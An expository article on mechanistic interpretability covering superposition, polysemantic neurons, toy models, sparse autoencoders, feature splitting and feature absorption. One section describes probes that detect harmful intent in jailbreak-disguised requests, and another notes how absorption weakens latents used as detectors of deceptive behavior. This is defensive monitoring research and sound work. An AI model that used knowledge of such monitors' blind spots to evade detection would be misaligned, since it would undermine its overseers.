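# Superposition and polysemanticity as obstacles to dividing neural networks into parts

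## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis, 2020 to 2022

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, and no engineer decides what each weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the weights do by splitting the trained network into parts and describing each part and how the parts interact. Choosing the parts has turned out to be hard because many neurons, the obvious candidates, are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

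People need to divide a neural network into parts to understand it because it has too many possible states to inspect one at a time. A layer of 512 neurons has 2^512 possible states, a number with 155 digits, even if each neuron can only be on or off. Describing the 512 neurons separately is manageable, provided that each description holds whatever the other neurons are doing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) make the same point about language models in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They see no way to understand or search the space of a network's internal states unless it can be divided into components that people can understand individually.

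A neuron is one unit of a network's hidden layer. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, giving one number for each input to the network. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons were the natural first candidate for the parts of a network because the architecture already defines them. Neuroscientists had also spent about a century studying brains cell by cell, with successes such as the discovery of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

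In image models, single neurons often worked well as parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, and found families of neurons that detect curves, with each neuron in a family responding to a different orientation. When they generated images to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they set the weights by hand to detect curves, the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

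Unit 55 of a later layer, mixed4e, did not fit. It had already appeared in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alex Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert about generating images that excite a neuron by adjusting random noise step by step. A single image may show only one of the things that excite the neuron, so they generated several at once and optimized them to differ from one another. The images for unit 55 showed cats, foxes and cars. They concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued against a hidden common theme because the generated images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shape that they all share. Unit 55 became a standard example of a polysemantic neuron,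 although researchers interpreted it differently in 2026.

The ambiguity of such neurons multiplies when they connect. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider any of them separately. Olah and colleagues also found a clue to where the ambiguity comes from. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron, and the weights into it spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so the mixing is hard to explain as a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues guessed that it saves neurons, and they called it superposition.

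### Features, directions and bases

If a network's parts are not single neurons, they may be combinations of neurons. For each input, a layer of m neurons produces m numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction.

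What counts as a property is less clear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because the mixtures "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" would count as features just as much as "cat" and "car". The second, any property humans can understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding may pick up chemical structure that no chemist has yet named. They tentatively settled on a third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. This definition also assumes that different large networks would dedicate neurons to the same properties.

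According to the linear representation hypothesis, activations break down into features that can be understood independently of one another, and each feature has its own direction. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis concerns only the step from features to activations, so computing a feature from the input, such as detecting a cat from pixels, can still be non-linear. Another reason to expect directions is that a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction.

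In some parts of a network, the coordinates do not indicate which directions represent features. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, carries information in a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating this vector and adjusting the surrounding weights to match changes its coordinates but not what the network computes, so no single coordinate can have a special meaning. Transformers also contain MLP layers, which pass their input through a row of neurons and add the result to the residual stream. Here the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so adjusting the weights no longer cancels out a rotation. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for units in a privileged basis. Such a basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does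 not guarantee it.

Superposition pushes features out of alignment with individual neurons. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. Using these extra directions causes interference, in which an active feature partly activates the directions of others. Interference is a small problem if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two of them will seldom be active at the same time. Language seems to be full of sparse features. Hardly any text mentions a given minor public figure, yet language models can produce facts about a great many such people, presumably more than they have neurons. On the superposition hypothesis, the network researchers observe is a noisy approximation of a much larger one with a neuron for every feature.

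### The toy model

In 2020, superposition was a conjecture about what training might do. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, later tested it on networks small enough to understand fully.

The input is a list x of n numbers, and each number is a feature by stipulation. Feature i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network first compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n:

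h = Wx

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the smaller space. The transpose of the same matrix expands h to full length again, a constant b (the bias) shifts each result, and a ReLU removes whatever is negative:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b so that the output x′ matches the input as closely as possible, under the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

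where the importance Iᵢ fixes how much an error on feature i counts.

Without the final ReLU, superposition never reduces the loss. The linear version keeps the m most important features, gives each its own dimension and drops the rest, whatever the sparsity. Its loss contains a penalty proportional to (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² for every pair of directions that are not perpendicular, and once the dimensions run out, this penalty outweighs the gain from representing more features. The ReLU can remove some of this interference. Suppose that only feature i is active, so the output for feature j should be zero. If the two directions point partly away from each other, the interference on j is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. If they point slightly towards each other, a small negative bias can push the interference below zero, and the ReLU then removes it too.

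In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained the model to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. With dense inputs, it represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Models with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly. As sparsity increased, superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones last.

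### A case small enough to calculate

A toy case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why sparsity determines whether a network uses superposition. Each feature is independently active with probability p = 1 − S, where S is the sparsity, and its value when active is uniform on [0,1].

One option is to share the dimension, with weights +1 and −1 and no bias. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. When both are active, the output for the smaller value is zero and the output for the larger is too low by the smaller value, so the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. This error averages 1/3 when both features are active, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error from sharing is p²/3.

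The alternative is to keep one feature perfectly and always guess the mean, p/2, for the other. The expected squared error is then the variance of the neglected feature, p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| p = 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |

For dense features, a dedicated dimension gives a quarter of the loss that sharing does. At p = 0.1, sharing is better, with about one-ninth of the loss. The two loss curves cross at p = 4/7, where the slope of the lower curve drops from 8/21 to 1/21 as p increases. The better arrangement therefore switches abruptly, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They mapped it by training ten models at each combination of sparsity and relative importance, and found regions in which the second feature went unrepresented, shared the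 dimension, or had it to itself.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases and found another arrangement, which appears when the features are dense and both important. Both weights are then close to 1/√2, and each output is the average of the two inputs. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, exactly the same as from keeping one feature and guessing the other. So with dense inputs, a dimension that stands for "feature 1" and a dimension that stands for "the average of both" can give the same loss, and the network's performance is no reason to prefer the first as its true part. Sparsity makes superposition worthwhile, but it also helps make the original features identifiable.

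### Geometry, and the return of the neuron

With many equally important features the arrangements become oddly regular. Elhage and colleagues gave the model 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured the dimensions per feature, D* = m/‖W‖²_F. The denominator is the sum of the squares of all the weights. It roughly counts the features represented, because the direction of a represented feature has length close to 1 and that of an ignored feature has length close to 0. As the inputs became sparser, D* did not fall smoothly. It lingered at 1 and again at 1/2, the value for antipodal pairs. A second measure gives the share of a dimension that belongs to one particular feature:

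Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction, so each feature in an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions, which Elhage and colleagues matched to shapes, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted). These shapes resemble the solutions to an old problem in physics and chemistry about how points that repel each other settle on a sphere. The team thought the pattern might be partly a quirk of the toy model.

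This model has no neurons in the strict sense, because its middle layer is a plain linear map and the rotation argument applies to it as it does to the residual stream. To connect superposition with polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU in the middle layer and trained the network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. When features were active 30 percent of the time or more, each neuron responded to a single feature. At 10 percent a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent all of them were highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, the layer contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as layers in real networks do, and many neurons had one strong feature along with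 weaker secondary ones. The experiment also showed that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. They had tried to build language models without it by making activations extremely sparse, in some models so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time. Superposition disappeared, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

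They explain this with an example of one neuron, which either fires or does not, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together. Each feature calls for a different next word. The loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for language models. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can give the correct word a probability of 1 when A occurs but only ⅓ otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the probability is always ½, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss, although there is only one neuron and no overlapping directions are involved. This result depends on the choice of loss, since under squared error, which the toy model uses, a neuron that fires on only one feature can do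 as well or better.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A network with no more features than dimensions can still spread each feature across all its neurons, using perpendicular directions, which makes every neuron polysemantic. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2023 that polysemanticity can arise by accident during training even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A polysemantic neuron therefore shows that neurons are poor units for dividing that part of the network, but not that the network represents more clean features there than it has neurons.

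### From the toy to real networks

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the toy model as a model organism, a setting designed to encourage superposition so that researchers can study it. That seems right, and it limits what the toy model can show about real networks. The experimenters know the toy model's features because they put them there. For a real network, nobody has a list of the features or knows how sparse or important they are, and the theory's predictions depend on their sparsity and importance. The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how much superposition a given language model has, or whether that model has a definite set of features at all.

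Most of the experiments also used independent features, but real features come in clusters. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, the model placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. When there was no room even for that, it merged a pair, a and b, into the single direction (a + b)/√2. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to store which words occur in passages of internet text. They found that interference between related words can be constructive, meaning that each word's presence helps to reconstruct the others. Interference in realistic data is therefore not only noise to filter out.

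Evidence from language models is suggestive but mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 features from the activity of small sets of neurons, in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, combinations of polysemantic neurons represented features such as the compound "social security". Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, although the team could not establish that those neurons respond to nothing else. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, only 5,203 of them captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. GPT-4's limitations may account for some of the poor explanations.

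Even if superposition is widespread, researchers still need a way to extract the features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, in theoretical models, recovering every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width that grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features, while methods that search for a sparse solution can work with a width that grows only linearly. Researchers exploit sparsity by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to recover feature directions from a finished model.

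In the toy model, researchers can check a proposed list of features against the true one. Real networks have no such list, so researchers have to judge a proposed set of neurons, directions or other units by asking four questions.

1. Are the parts complete? Together they should account for everything the network does at that point, with nothing of consequence left over.
2. Are they indivisible? A part that means "A or B", like the lone neuron above, may break into simpler ones.
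3. Are they unique? A second search with different settings should return the same list, and not a rival that fits equally well.
4. Does the network itself use them? Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and left the matter open. One check is to alter a part and see whether the later layers and the output change as its description predicts.

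## Sparse autoencoders and what they leave unexplained, 2023 to 2025

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that these directions are the model's features, and they can test whether the proposed parts are complete by measuring what the approximation leaves out.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

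An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x, with m coordinates, into n numbers, where n is usually much larger than m:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

Each number fᵢ is the activation of one unit, called a latent. The decoder gives every latent a direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds the directions up in proportion to the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts the weights W, the biases b and c, and the directions to minimize the average, over many activation vectors, of

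L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Training uses no labels. Researchers describe each latent afterwards by reading the inputs that activate it.

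Because there are more latents (n) than coordinates (m), many different combinations of latents add up to the same activation vector. Sparsity narrows the choice. For example, three latents in a plane might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (0.6, 0.8) could then be the third latent at strength 1, or the first at 0.6 together with the second at 0.8. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the single latent and 1.4λ for the pair, so the single latent gives the lower loss. The penalty also shapes the directions during training. If the model often produces vectors along (0.6, 0.8), pointing a spare latent that way lowers the loss. If most features were active at once, the vectors would fill the plane and no such direction would stand out.

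The penalty also makes latents activate too weakly. When one latent with the right direction reconstructs a vector of length 1, the loss at activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so some error remains even though the direction is correct. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input.

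Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful search methods because these might extract features that are present in the activations but that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could explain. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents.

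One of the SAE's latents fires on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 percent of the training data but 81 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron matches the latent. The one whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team subtracted the latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. This is good evidence that the model uses the latent's direction, because the SAE was trained only on the activations and not on anything the model later computes from them.

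The team picked the Arabic latent because it was easy to check. For a broader comparison, one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Looking only at the inputs that excite a unit most can make a polysemantic neuron seem monosemantic, so Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small and the only rater was a member of the team, but tests with a language model as the judge also favored latents. When given a description of a unit and asked which tokens the unit makes more likely, the model was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

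An SAE might also find patterns that come from the text rather than the model. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the transformer's weights and training another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents fired on a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. So the clearer latents from the trained model partly reflect what that model learned.

A set of latents can be interpretable but incomplete. To test for completeness, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The 4,096 latents preserved 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to lowering the loss. The largest SAE, with a weaker sparsity penalty, preserved 94.5 percent. They warned against taking these percentages at face value because they expected a long tail of rare features, each lowering the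 loss very little.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the activations' variance. The share of latents that were dead, meaning they did not fire once in 10 million tokens, was 2 percent in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

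The best-known latent fires on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent never gets that high in ordinary use, so the result shows that its direction can control the output but is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses it. Switching latents off is a less extreme test. In one example, the model was given a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone and had to predict how he feels. Switching off a latent for wanting to be alone or one for sadness weakened the answer "sad" more than switching off any other latent.

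The team looked for gaps by checking whether the SAE had a latent for each member of a known family of concepts. Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, yet the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends mostly on how often it occurs in the training text. The chance of having one passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of working latents, so an SAE with 12 million working latents will probably have one for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion working latents to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

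An SAE can capture a concept through a combination of latents even if no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The borough count is therefore an ambiguous test of completeness. The SAE may have failed to find 40 percent of the borough features, or the model may have no separate features for some boroughs and represent them by combining broader properties.

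### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Chris Olah took the first view in an essay published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The largest Sonnet SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighborhood, Olah estimated that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found. Olah called these rare features the dark matter of neural networks and compared the SAE to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. On this view, the list of parts is incomplete because the model has so many features, and a larger SAE would find more of them, although Olah thought the rarest might stay out of reach.

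The phrase has a second meaning, the reconstruction error itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether that error looks like a collection of features still to be found. They used published SAEs for three open models, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and about 247,000 activation vectors. For each SAE they computed the error e = x − x̂ and fitted the linear map B that best predicts it from the original activation:

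e = Bx + r

Here Bx is the linear part of the error and r is whatever the map fails to predict, the nonlinear part. They fitted B on 150,000 of the vectors and tested it on the rest.

The errors were surprisingly predictable. The linear map accounted for between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. A linear prediction of the error's squared length captured 70 to 95 percent of its variance. Undershooting by the latents does not explain this predictability. If it did, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, and it does not.

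In the middle layers, larger SAEs reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. They also did worst on the same tokens as the smaller SAEs. In other layers the nonlinear part shrank a little. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. They concluded that the nonlinear part probably contains few undiscovered features of the kind an SAE can learn.

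The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's output, since adding it back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. Some of it may come from the SAE rather than the model, because it depends partly on the SAE's own output. But the encoder does not seem to be the cause, because a slower, more thorough way of choosing the active latents cut the total error slightly and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

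Gao and colleagues found a similar floor using a different method. Their formula for how the error of GPT-4 SAEs falls with size fits much better when it includes a constant error that remains however many latents are added. With 32 active latents, the fitted constant is about 20 percent of the variance. Both results are extrapolations beyond the SAEs that anyone has trained. Still, they are evidence against the idea that SAEs are incomplete only because they have too few latents, and part of the activation may not be a sparse sum of directions.

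### Measuring the loss in training compute

SAE papers usually report a score called "loss recovered", which makes these errors look less important than they are. It compares the model's prediction loss in three cases: L for the intact model, L_SAE when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L₀ when zeros replace them.

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L₀ − L)

Zeroing the residual stream in the middle of a model makes the loss, L₀, very high, so almost any reconstruction scores well. If the loss is 2 for the intact model, 13 with the stream zeroed and 3 with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE recovers 91 percent of the loss. Yet a rise from 2 to 3 can be the difference between a strong language model and a very weak one. The 79 percent from the one-layer model is less inflated, because that comparison removed only an MLP layer.

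In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on interpretability, Bushnaq argued for expressing the increase in loss from inserting an SAE in terms of training compute. A language model's loss falls fairly regularly as training compute increases, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. The increase in loss can therefore be converted into the compute needed to train a model from scratch that predicts text as badly as the model with the SAE inserted. Gao and colleagues reported both measures for their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and ran on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, and it left GPT-4 performing like a model trained with 10 percent of the compute.

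Bushnaq knew of no better result and guessed that most SAEs scored between 1 and 10 percent. The result also came from a single SAE at one layer, whereas tracing a computation through the model needs SAEs at many layers, which could degrade the model's performance further. Nor does the compute figure measure the share of features found, because an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or nine-tenths, and raise the loss only slightly if those features are rare.

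Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed that the problem was real and easy to overlook, but noted that the right scaling curve is hard to establish. He guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and thought researchers should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

Later SAEs have fixed some of the early faults. Gao and colleagues cut the share of dead latents to 7 percent in their 16-million-latent SAE, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. But good reconstruction does not guarantee the right latents. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent at a time, by having a separate latent for every possible vector, and nobody would learn anything from it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*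 (2026) reports a test of four state-of-the-art designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Synthetic features may be harder or easier to find than those of a language model, but so large a gap makes variance explained a poor measure of whether an SAE has found all of a network's parts.

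### Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team, tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activation's coordinates and learns the weights from labeled examples. The team compared it with probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

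The linear probe generalized better instead, scoring above 0.999 on jailbreaks that were absent from its training data, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. A probe with a single latent could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar requests, but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

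SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results from simpler methods when they looked for flaws of this kind.

Researchers disagree about how far the experiment bears on completeness. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, might not beat a linear probe. The failure could mean that "harmful intent" is a blend of many basic concepts in the model, which a linear probe can combine freely but a few latents cannot capture. Smith and colleagues also considered that explanation, along with the possibility that the SAE had failed to learn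 the concept.

Marks's objection is weaker against another of their measurements. They trained a full linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, and compared it with the probe on the original activations. The two scored nearly the same on familiar requests, but on the new jailbreaks the probe on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when the SAE was trained further on chat. Both probes could blend concepts freely, so the reconstruction had most likely lost information relevant to the task.

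This result and other disappointing ones on practical tasks led the team to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though they kept using SAEs to explore models and debug data. Researchers had hoped that latents would capture the true set of concepts inside a model, but Smith and colleagues were also no longer sure that such a set exists.

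## Feature splitting and the search for a unique set of parts, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues found that, in their one-layer language model, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replaced broad latents in a small one. They called this feature splitting. If a network has one right set of parts, a larger SAE should instead keep the smaller SAE's latents and add others that it missed.

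One of their examples is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on all base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents has three, one that fires mainly on letters, one that fires mainly on digits, and a third that followed no obvious rule until the team decoded the strings that activate it most and found readable text. The SAE with 16,384 latents has many more.

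Feature splitting does not rule out a unique set of parts. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an "idealized set of features", and that a smaller SAE uses one latent for each cluster of similar features in that set. On this view, the narrowest latents are the true parts. But the latents did not form a strict tree, because some narrow latents combined several broad ones.

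That pattern suggests that the narrow latents may instead be compounds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each colored shape, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the nine compounds over the six simple parts.

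### Feature absorption

When one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies a word starting with S, the sparsity penalty can stop the more general latent from firing on some tokens that have its feature. Suppose that 100 tokens start with S and 10 of them are "short". An SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" uses 110 firings to describe them. But if the direction of the "short" latent also includes the S direction, the general latent doesn't have to fire on those 10 tokens. That takes 90 + 10 = 100 firings, and the reconstruction is just as accurate. The usual penalty adds up activation strengths instead of counting firings, but it also favors the combined latent. If both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, the combined latent must fire at √2, so the total is about 104 instead of 110.

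Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and reproduced it in a toy setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them. When the team changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

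They found the same thing in Gemma 2. One latent in an early layer seems to detect tokens that start with S, but on "short" it stays off and a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The damage disappeared when the team removed the S component from the latent's direction before switching it off, so the model was using that component.

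Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Allowing more active latents reduced it but also made latents fire on words they should ignore. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone using a latent as a detector, for instance of deceptive behavior, because a latent that looks right in every example may still miss an arbitrary set of cases.

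In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute splitting and absorption to SAE training that rewards sparsity on each input separately. They prove, for a pair of latents, that the usual penalty is lower when one latent takes over part of the other's role. Training similarly favors merging in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents, because merging two latents frees a place for a third. They add a penalty, calculated over a whole batch of inputs, that discourages an SAE from spreading one feature over several latents with similar directions. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. If these results hold, the latents an SAE finds depend on the choice of penalty as well as on the network.

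### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and indivisible, and they devised separate tests for completeness and indivisibility. The completeness test, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They applied it mainly to eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

They matched each latent in the larger SAE to the most similar direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding latents with a similarity above 0.7 to the smaller SAE usually made its reconstruction worse, because it already represented the same information. These latents could be swapped in for their counterparts but not added alongside them. Adding latents below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, so they carried information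 that the smaller SAE had missed. When the team compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one fell into this second group, which shows that the smaller SAE was incomplete and not just less detailed. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure". On text that activates it, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

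Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are indivisible by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the latent directions of another SAE. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 SAE from about four of 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

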